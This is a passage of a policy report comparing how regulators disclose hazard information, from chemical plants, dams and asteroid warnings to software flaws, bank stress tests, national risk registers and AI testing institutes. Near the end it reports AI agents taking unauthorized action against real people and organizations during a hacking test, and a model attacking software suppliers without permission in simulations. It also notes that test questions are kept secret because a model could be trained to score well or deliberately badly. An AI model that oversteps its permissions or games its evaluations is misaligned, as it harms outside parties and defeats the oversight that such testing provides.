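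Two years later a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen burned more than 5,000 tons of products and spread soot over the surrounding area. Officials took five days to publish a list of what had burned. As in Crosby, people wanted to know what they had been breathing, and an attacker would have learned little from the list.

### Nuclear reactors

The dispute over the early American reactor studies was about whether to publish the estimated consequences of an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now publishes such estimates routinely. In 2012, for example, it published detailed models of severe accidents at the Peach Bottom and Surry plants. The models predicted almost no early deaths from radiation. People within about 10 miles of a reactor also receive regular instructions on warnings and evacuation.

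The NRC is more restrictive with security information. It took its entire website offline in October 2001 and restored it piece by piece after checking for material that might help terrorists. In 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections. Two years later it began to release the inspectors' cover letters, which show whether the inspectors found a problem but do not describe it. It also publishes the overall results of mock attacks on nuclear plants, but does not name the plants that did badly.

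The most closely guarded unclassified material is safeguards information, a category that Congress created in 1980. It covers details of how a plant protects itself against theft and sabotage, such as the layout of its alarms. A person must need the information for a specific purpose and pass a background check to see it. Lawyers and experts who oppose a plant in a licensing case can qualify. Congress told the NRC to impose only the restrictions that safety and security require.

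The NRC has not always managed that. In March 2006 a solution of highly enriched uranium leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the Navy. The leak could have started an uncontrolled chain reaction. A secrecy policy adopted in 2004 to protect the plant from outsiders also spared its managers embarrassment, because it kept the leak from the public until the NRC mentioned it in a report to Congress in 2007. The NRC then released many of the documents it had withheld.

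In 2012 Richard Perkins, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), accused the agency of using security as an excuse to black out parts of a study he had led on how dam failures could flood reactors. The NRC replied that it had consulted the agencies responsible for dams. The dispute was hard to resolve because the same information revealed a safety problem at the reactor and could help an attacker target the dam.

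Information shared privately with a trusted recipient may also fail to reach the people who need it. After 2001 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare ways to cool a reactor after a large fire or explosion, and it described these measures privately to Japan's regulator. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the regulator had not passed this information on to the companies running the reactors.

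### Dams

The US Army Corps of Engineers keeps a national inventory of about 92,000 dams, each with a hazard rating. "High" means a failure would probably kill someone. "Significant" means it would probably kill nobody but could do serious economic or other damage, and "low" means it would do little harm beyond the owner's property. The rating depends only on the consequences of failure, so a dam in perfect condition can rate "high". The inventory records condition separately.

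For many dams, engineers also draw inundation maps, which show where the water would go if the dam failed, how deep it would be and how soon it would arrive. Residents need these maps because a dam failure can flood streets that no ordinary river flood would reach. But a collection of them would show an attacker which dams threaten the most people.

After September 2001 the Corps withheld the hazard ratings from the public, and federal agencies generally restricted the maps to emergency managers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, required anyone else to justify their request and sign a confidentiality agreement. The Associated Press had to request records state by state to report in 2019 that at least 1,688 high-hazard dams were in poor or unsatisfactory condition.

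An emergency at California's Oroville Dam helped to change this. In February 2017, damage to the dam's spillways forced about 188,000 people to leave their homes. Within months the state passed a law requiring inundation maps for all but its low-hazard dams, and it now publishes the maps online. In 2021 the Army Corps of Engineers made public most of the hazard and condition ratings in its national inventory and added flood maps for many of its own dams.

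### Where regulators agree and disagree

All these regulators are willing to tell people what to do in an emergency, and none would publish where a plant's guards are positioned. They disagree about how freely to share information about an accident's consequences. A chemical plant's worst-case circle and a dam's flood map both show the area an accident could affect, but a Californian can download the flood map at home and has to visit a reading room to see the circle.

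The difference may have more to do with history than with security. The dispute over chemical plants took place when the internet was new and officials were worried about anonymous searches. California reopened the question for dams just after an evacuation, when the danger of not having maps was obvious. A better argument for treating the two differently is that a large dam is very hard to destroy, whereas criminals had already tried to blow up a chemical tank. But that argument is about how easy an attack would be, and regulators could restrict details about that without hiding the danger zone.

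Regulators let people ask the online system for chemical plants about one address without releasing the database behind it. AI developers could adopt a similar compromise by letting a hospital or a DNA manufacturer ask whether a hazard affects it, while keeping the full threat model private.

### Evidence about accidents and attacks

No known study has isolated the effect of public access to worst-case scenarios on accidents. EPA reports that accidental releases in its most strictly regulated group of plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. But SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that industrial releases that injured or killed people rose nearly 50% in recent years. The two figures count different things, and neither is strong evidence about the effect of openness, because the scenarios stayed in the reading rooms throughout.

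The evidence that information helps people survive is better. EPA cites a 2025 review which found that educating people before an emergency improved their knowledge and their intention to act, although people do not always do what they intend. In 1999, Wayne Graham of the US Bureau of Reclamation used past floods to estimate death rates from dam failures. He estimated that a flood strong enough to destroy houses would kill about 15% of people if they had no warning. With 15 to 60 minutes' warning, it would kill 4% if they had only a vague idea of the flood's severity and 2% if they understood it well. Inundation maps can provide that understanding, though Graham did not test whether the public needed them in advance.

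Nobody has shown that published hazard data helped an attacker in any of these fields. EPA cites researchers who found 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites worldwide, but no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had deliberately set the fire in West, Texas, but others disputed this and nobody has been charged. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the restricted data would be safe to publish, because attackers could not easily get it for most of that time.

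EPA could in principle test whether publication reduces accidents by posting the worst-case scenarios for half the plants and comparing the two groups. But from 2014 to 2023 all the plants had only 335 accidents that affected people or property outside the fence. If publication cut accidents by 10%, a ten-year trial would produce about 151 accidents in one group and 168 in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Attacks are so much rarer that the trial would provide almost no evidence about them.

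## How do asteroid, software and banking rules fix the moment of disclosure?

Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and dams have argued mostly about what to publish. Astronomers, software security teams and financial regulators have also written rules about when to disclose. Each rule sets a disclosure threshold, a condition stated in advance that triggers publication or notification. The threshold can be a probability, a deadline or an event.

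| Field | Trigger | Clock | Who may delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | More than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, for an object over 10 meters | None stated | Nobody formally |
| Software flaws found by Google Project Zero | A private report to the software's maker | 90 days | Project Zero, usually by 14 days at most |
| Software flaws held by the US government | An agency learns of a new flaw that isn't public | Deadlines for review, but not for disclosure | A board of federal agencies |
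| Companies on US stock markets | The company decides that a cyber incident is material | Four business days | The Attorney General |
| Large US banks | A scheduled stress test | By June 30 | The Federal Reserve, by changing its own rule |

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of astronomers and space agencies that NASA coordinates, must warn of any object larger than 10 meters that has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It notifies the United Nations, which passes the warning on to governments. IAWN chose these thresholds with the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum for space agencies. The two groups' *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) explains that most objects above 10 meters can cause effects on the ground. The 1% threshold was a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late,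 and the groups thought people could understand it.

The asteroid rules also set triggers for action. Governments should start preparing if an object over 20 meters has more than a 10% chance of hitting Earth within 20 years. Space agencies should start planning a mission if an object over 50 meters has more than a 1% chance of doing so within 50 years.

IAWN issued its first formal warning on January 29, 2025, two days after the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid a month earlier. The warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a 1.3% chance of impact and a likely size of 40 to 90 meters, and said that blast damage could reach 50 km from the impact site. It added that the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent", but would more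 likely fall back below 1%.

The estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and was below 1% by February 21. On February 24, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% and gave the all-clear.

An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth often rises before it collapses, as a simplified example shows. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 1,000,000 km long, with every position equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km across and lies on the line, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Even if astronomers calculate perfectly, a warning issued at 1.3% will be a false alarm 98.7% of the time.

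While the estimated impact probability was still rising, IAWN members agreed on February 4 to notify governments again if it passed 10% or fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). Deciding in advance to announce an all-clear is a good idea that other fields could copy, because people may otherwise remember the alarm and never hear that it is over.

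The trigger determined when to notify, but not which details to publish. IAWN's *21st Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that some participants struggled to decide whether to post the corridor where the asteroid might land. NASA and the European Space Agency also held back updates until they had resolved differences between their figures. This informal delay made the announcements clearer, and the risk of a cover-up was low because independent centers were calculating the same orbit.

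The trigger also covers only impacts on Earth. When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, an impact that might have endangered satellites. The James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues calculated that it will pass 22,900 km (± 800 km) from the Moon's center, so it will miss (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). That same month, IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026) concluded that threats to bodies other than Earth do not require formal alerts.

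A more general weakness is that the 1% threshold is the same for a 15-meter rock and one a kilometer wide. Suppose a warning costs $20 million in disruption and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the asteroid hit. The warning is worthwhile if the probability of impact is above 0.2%, because the expected savings then exceed $20 million. If the preventable damage were 100 times greater, the threshold should fall to 0.002%. Astronomers can tolerate this flaw because NASA and the European Space Agency list much smaller probabilities online, but it would be serious in a field where the public hears nothing until the threshold is met.

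### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Unlike an asteroid warning, a public warning about a software flaw can increase the danger by helping hackers. Someone who finds a flaw could announce it at once, which exposes users, or tell only the software's maker, who may do nothing. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maker a period to repair it, and then publishes.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though it may add 14 days if the maker commits to finishing within them. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

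Before setting a deadline for software makers to fix flaws, Google's researchers had let them choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), which has since updated its account. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under the deadline. The team had made 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

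These figures suggest that deadlines work, but there was no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some software makers rush to fix the flaws it reports at the expense of flaws reported without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also made an earlier disclosure. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the change for the team, explained that a chip company may fix a flaw long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. With early notice, phone makers know to expect a fix.

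The notices also put pressure on Google. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six unfixed flaws that had passed their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and the oldest had been reported 231 days earlier. Google's own team publishes the company's missed deadlines alongside those of other companies.

### Flaws that governments keep

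A spy agency that finds a software flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it against foreign computers. The US government decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reported that the White House published a charter in November 2017 for the process, whose rules had been classified. An agency that learns of a new, nonpublic flaw must submit it for review. Other agencies have five business days to respond, and a board weighs the benefit of using the flaw against the danger to people who rely on the software. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it must reconsider within a year.

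The charter sets deadlines for deciding, but the board can keep a flaw secret indefinitely by renewing its decision. The charter also exempts some flaws, such as those that foreign partners share on condition of secrecy.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the danger of waiting to disclose a software flaw. The National Security Agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. WannaCry used it the next month to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Hospitals that had not installed the fix suffered most.

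Outsiders can't easily judge whether the process has improved. The first public figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it withheld, so outsiders couldn't calculate the share it disclosed.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

In 2026, AI models began to find software flaws much faster than people could repair them. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. To its knowledge, maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were too recent to expect a fix, and Anthropic had sent more than 3,000 without an independent check. But it had about 38,000 candidate vulnerabilities in total, and outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

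Maintainers were also getting reports from many other people. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and inquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws.

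Duplicate reports undermine the reason for secrecy. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers buy goods for free, and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Anand also used a language model to turn a published fix into a working attack in half an hour. In another case, a researcher and several Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

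Ninety days may therefore leave users exposed for too long while still giving too little time to volunteers who get 70 reports a month. Valsorda argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that confidentiality matters much less once attackers can use their own models to find the flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy similarly argues that AI agents can build attacks from public clues, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). If so, Project Zero's early notices may be riskier than they were in 2025, because attackers can point an AI agent at the named product.

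AI companies have responded in different ways. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* left the time for repairs open-ended by default, on the grounds that complex flaws might need longer. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces its 90-day deadline with 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension, and says it will try to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many reports. The pace matters at least as much as the deadline, since a volunteer can't fix a hundred flaws in 30 days.

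The federal government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of flaws that AI finds. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War manage it, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Department of War includes the National Security Agency, so the old conflict between fixing flaws and exploiting them may well recur.

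Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can repeat the calculation to check that it hasn't changed. An AI developer could publish hashes of the redacted parts of a risk assessment, so that it couldn't quietly rewrite those parts before releasing them.

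### Four business days

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies may leave out technical details that would interfere with their response to the incident.

The Attorney General can delay the announcement if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 days, or longer if the SEC allows it. The company that would be embarrassed therefore does not decide whether to delay.

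AT&T's case shows the rule working roughly as intended. In April 2024 the company learned that hackers had taken records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T announced the theft on July 12. Investors and customers had to wait about 12 weeks after the company learned of the theft, but its filing disclosed the delays and who had approved them.

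The weak point of the SEC's rule is that the deadline runs from the company's own decision that an incident is material. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but a nervous one may keep investigating. California's 15-day deadline for AI incidents avoids this problem by running from discovery. Some companies instead reported incidents to the SEC before deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different section of the form for these reports, because investors might otherwise confuse minor incidents with serious ones.

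Criminals can also exploit such a rule. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack. The rule had not yet taken effect, but threatening to report a victim is an obvious way to press it for a ransom.

### Bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In early 2009 investors knew that American banks had made bad loans but not which banks could survive them. On May 7 regulators published stress test results for each of the 19 largest. In the simulated recession, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, and ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital.

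The announcement calmed investors, and most of the ten banks raised the money privately. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later called it one of the turning points of the crisis. But the Treasury had promised capital to any of these banks that could not raise it, so a bad published result did not mean that a bank would fail. The government was also supporting the banks in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much publishing the results achieved.

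European regulators published the results of gentler stress tests in July 2010. Only 7 of 91 banks failed, and the two large Irish banks that took part passed. Ireland needed an international bailout that November, largely because of its banks. Publishing the results on schedule did little good because the tests were too easy.

Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner's *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018) uses a mathematical model to examine how much regulators should reveal. In a simplified version, each of five banks must immediately raise $100 million to fund a project that will earn a $20 million profit. It can raise the money only by selling its existing assets. The regulator knows what each bank's assets are worth, but buyers do not, so they pay the average value for the group a bank appears to belong to.

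In normal times the assets are worth $80, $90, $100, $120 and $130 million. In a crisis they are worth $60, $80, $90, $110 and $120 million.

| What the regulator publishes | Normal times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All sell for 104, and 5 projects go ahead | All sell for 92, and none go ahead |
| Every bank's value | 3 projects go ahead | 2 projects go ahead |
| Only a pass or a fail | All pass, and 5 projects go ahead | Four pass and sell for 100, and 4 projects go ahead |

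In normal times the regulator does best to stay silent, because the strong banks in effect insure the weak ones. Full disclosure destroys that insurance, just as nobody would sell you fire insurance after your house had burned down. In the crisis, silence doesn't work because the banks' average value is too low. The regulator then does best by giving a failing grade only to the weakest bank, because the other four are worth exactly 100 on average. Buyers know how the regulator grades the banks and pay a fair price for the group, so the grades don't deceive them.

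Strong banks may not cooperate. Suppose the strongest bank is worth 130 and knows it. The four passing banks would sell for 102.5 each, but this bank would refuse because it would lose 27.5 on the sale and earn only 20 from its project. The regulator would have to put it in a stronger group whose banks sell for at least 110 each, and only three projects could go ahead. If a strong bank could prove its own value, it would have even more reason to leave the group, which could start the unraveling that makes silent companies look dangerous.

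This is a good argument for coarse grades in banking, but it does not transfer easily to physical hazards. In the model, withholding details helps because buyers can spread losses among banks. Families below a weak dam can't share their flood losses with families below a strong one, so giving them an average of the two dams' safety would only mislead them.

### When written triggers help

A written trigger for disclosure is most useful when the person who must announce bad news would rather not. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its alarming reactor study from the public for eight years, and British ministers reassured people for ten years that beef was safe. A rule that required publication within a year of receiving an assessment would have forced them to explain any delay. The rule would also have needed to cover unfinished work, because officials could otherwise have left the reactor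 study in draft.

A rule that triggers disclosure at a set probability works only if different experts can calculate that probability and agree on it. Astronomers can do this because they know the laws of motion and can keep observing the asteroid. Nobody can yet do the same for the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. If a law required a developer to publish whenever that chance passed 1%, the developer could estimate 0.9% and nobody could prove the estimate wrong. A date, a completed test or the first internal use of a model would make a better trigger, because an outsider can check whether it has happened.

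People also adapt to rules. For years the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models secret, partly so that banks could not arrange their loans to suit the test. In October 2025 it proposed publishing them, which would make the tests easier to challenge but also to game. A developer that knows which test score triggers disclosure has a similar incentive to design the test so that its model scores just below the threshold.

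A repair deadline makes sense only when someone can make the repair. If an outside tester finds a way around Larkfield's filter, the company can fix it, and a 90-day deadline controlled by the tester would give it good reason to hurry. But if people have already downloaded a dangerous model, Larkfield can't withdraw the copies, just as no software update could have protected people from the altered bird flu virus. Publishing the method on day 90 would help attackers, while everyone else could do little in response. A rule for such cases should set a date for announcing that the danger exists and for reviewing what remains secret, and treat the release of dangerous details as a separate decision.

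## What do governments publish of their own risk assessments?

Governments have set disclosure deadlines for banks and listed companies, but rarely for their own assessments of national risks. Britain publishes much of its national assessment by choice. The United States completed assessments in 2011 and 2015, but outsiders had to file requests and a lawsuit to get most of the documents. Both governments also test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Britain has become more open about its results, while the American testers stopped publishing theirs in 2026.

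### Britain's public and classified versions

The British government classifies its main assessment of national dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, but publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on July 14 and is meant for emergency planners, businesses and charities.

The UK's 2026 National Risk Register covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local areas then challenge it, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score risks from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact.

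The likelihood scores are easy to misread because officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over two. The table converts each score into a chance per year.

| Score | Chance over the whole period | Per year, for an accident or natural hazard | Per year, for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5.6% | 2.5% to 13% |
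| 3 | 1% to 5% | 0.2% to 1% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 0.04% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |

An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a flood with the same score. A future pandemic scores 4, which means a chance of between 1% and 5.6% a year, and its impact would be catastrophic, with up to half the population ill. These are remarkably frank estimates for a government to publish, and a hospital or a supermarket chain can use them to plan.

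The scales are least informative about the worst hazards. In the 2023 edition, any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths got the top impact score, and the pandemic scenario had about 840,000. The lowest likelihood score has no lower limit, so a risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in a million get the same score. Readers have to rely on the descriptions to compare catastrophes.

### What the register leaves out

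In 2023 the UK Government based its register directly on the classified assessment for the first time, and promised to leave information out only for reasons such as national security. According to the 2026 guide, the government does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas, so readers can't tell how many there are.

An earlier edition described possible attacks on Britain and its allies without scoring them, as Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* noted. The security reason fits here, because a score for the likelihood of a Russian attack would reveal what British intelligence thinks of Russia's intentions, and a change in the score might reveal that Britain had a new source.

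The register also contains little about how prepared the country is. It describes what a response would require, such as stockpiles or temporary housing, but doesn't assess what is already in place, which is a large part of a complete risk assessment. There is a good case for leaving this out for terrorism, since a list of unprepared cities would help an attacker. The case is much weaker for floods and natural pandemics, because nobody plans them.

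The 2026 edition describes AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example by automating cyberattacks so that they are faster and easier to launch. The government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so AI does not appear on the chart of likelihood and impact. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, adds that the science and technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

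The chronic category suits the slow effects of AI on jobs, but a model that helped someone start an epidemic or disable a power grid would cause a sudden emergency. The public register gives a range for the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, which is also very hard to estimate. Officials could try to give a similar range for an AI disaster, even a wide one, or explain why they think no estimate is possible.

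### The American assessment that went missing

In 2011 President Obama ordered a national preparedness system, and the Department of Homeland Security wrote a Strategic National Risk Assessment to support it. The assessment was supposed to establish what could go wrong, how likely it was and what the consequences would be. That December the department published a short summary that named the main hazards but left out the estimates of how often they would happen and how many people they would kill.

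The department finished an unclassified update in 2015 and did not publish it. *SNRA FAQ* (2019), written by the update's technical lead, describes the assessment as "buried" in the department for seven years and attributes this mostly to bureaucracy. The department dissolved the office responsible for the 2011 version while that office was still writing up the results, which interrupted the peer review. Classification also made the 2011 version less useful to the government's own planners.

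Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, asked for the Strategic National Risk Assessment documents in September 2017 and sued in January 2018. By March it still did not know which agency held the current version, according to its paper *Our Strategic National Risk Assessment Is Missing* (2018).

In 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the same department, refused to give another requester four of the records. It relied on an exemption that protects officials' internal deliberations, though it had found no security problem with releasing the records. A year later it was withholding only parts of four records. An unofficial website, *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)*, now hosts the 2015 findings and the technical appendix.

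The British and American documents cover much the same hazards, so the danger of the contents is unlikely to explain why the two governments differ in what they publish. Britain has an office that regularly publishes a register, which planners around the country expect, whereas no outside readers were waiting for the next report from an American office when it closed.

### The ecosystem assessment

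Even in Britain, the government may withhold an assessment made outside the regular cycle. In October 2025 it had planned to publish an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security, but it did not. Newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had blocked it for being too negative. Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, filed an information request, and on January 20, 2026 the government published a 14-page version.

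The official text states with high confidence that the loss of ecosystems threatens British security and prosperity. It also judges that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, including the Amazon and Congo rainforests, the northern forests and the coral reefs of South East Asia. It says there is a "realistic possibility" that some will begin to collapse from 2030. British intelligence agencies use that phrase to mean a chance of roughly 40% to 50%.

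The Times reported that the government had shortened the document, and in February ITV News reported on a fuller leaked version. The missing passages reportedly warned that shrinking rivers in the Himalayas could raise tensions between China, India and Pakistan, possibly leading to nuclear war. They also reportedly predicted more migration to Britain and more polarized and populist politics there.

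If the press accounts are right, the cuts removed both intelligence analysts' views on a war between three nuclear powers and a forecast about British voters. Britain has a reasonable diplomatic interest in withholding the analysts' views, because it has to deal with all three powers. But the forecast about voters wouldn't help an attacker. The reported objection, that the assessment was too negative, isn't a security reason, and it would apply to any honest assessment of a catastrophe.

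The government also hid the cuts by publishing a shorter document instead of one with visible redactions. If it had blacked out the paragraph about the Himalayas, it would have protected the same material, and Parliament would have known there was something to ask about.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups spent three days rehearsing the response to a severe flu pandemic, in a drill called Exercise Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, with up to half the population infected and 200,000 to 400,000 deaths expected. The official report, finished in July 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The problems it listed included local services' doubts that social care could cope with the patients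 hospitals would have to discharge.

The government did not publish the report at first. After COVID-19 reached Britain, a former official told the Telegraph that people had been reluctant to release the findings because doing so would terrify the public. Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The health department resisted, arguing mainly that officials needed to develop policy in private. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released the report that October, after the information regulator pressed the department for an answer.

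The first reason relied on the myth of public panic. The second was somewhat persuasive in 2017, when officials were still deciding what to do, but hardly at all by the spring of 2020. Neither reason was about security, and a security argument would also have been weak. A state planning a biological attack could have guessed, without being told, that British care homes would be overwhelmed.

By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons, according to the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. The government had moved many of its emergency planners to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and publishing the report would not have given it more planners. However, care home managers and opposition politicians could have asked awkward questions in 2018 if they had read the report. COVID-19 also differed from flu in ways that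 the exercise did not cover.

In July 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that governments in the United Kingdom publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, unless national security prevents it. This rule would have required the Cygnus report to be published by January 2017. The exception is sensible but needs an outside check, because the officials who would invoke it are the ones whose plans had failed.

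### What Britain's AI testers publish

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential because developers could otherwise manipulate the tests. The institute aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

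Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that had them could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a poor score made the model look safer. This reason applies less to other details of a method, such as how many experts took part and how long the testers worked. Those details let outsiders judge the result, and a developer can't do much with them to manipulate its score.

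The policy is less clear about who decides what counts as proprietary. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that Britain had announced no plan to require testing before release. A developer that disliked an AISI report could therefore refuse to provide its next model. That possibility can influence what a tester is willing to publish, even if no developer makes the threat. Allowing developers to request cuts, but requiring AISI to record each request and the reason for it, would make that influence easier to see.

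In May 2024 AISI published results for five leading models without naming them, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. Anonymous results can show how fast AI is advancing, but they can't help a hospital decide which model to buy. The institute started naming models that November, when it and its American counterpart published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes published tests of OpenAI's o1 in December.

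In 2026 AISI often named the models it tested. Its publications include tests of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI published these findings even though they were unwelcome to the companies concerned, which suggests that developers do not have a complete veto over what it publishes.

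The models that AISI names in that list are mostly ones it tested for hacking or for misbehavior. Of its recent publications on biology, one examines whether removing dangerous data from a model's training protects it, and another examines whether AI agents can rebuild published biological tools, but neither summary ranks the leading chatbots. AISI has not explained this difference. One plausible reason is that an attacker could use a ranking of how well models help with dangerous biology to choose one, while software defenders can use a ranking for hacking. Commercial sensitivity would also explain the difference, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

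AISI has also reported on its own failure. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute published an incident report, followed by a description of its security changes on October 1 and an analysis on October 23 of why the model, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. Health ministries and nuclear regulators have often taken years to admit similar failures.

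### What American AI testers publish

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department.

In May 2026 the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The government did not publish the terms, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted, so the public doesn't know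 what a developer may ask the center to delete.

Only a handful of those evaluations have become public reports. One, in April 2026, named DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Testers have more freedom with such models because they don't need the developer's permission and the developer can't punish them by withdrawing access. The American government also has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese models are behind. Both matter when interpreting published results that are mostly about foreign products.

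Soon afterward, in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The order came after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, officials also made the center take down its announcement of the three agreements.

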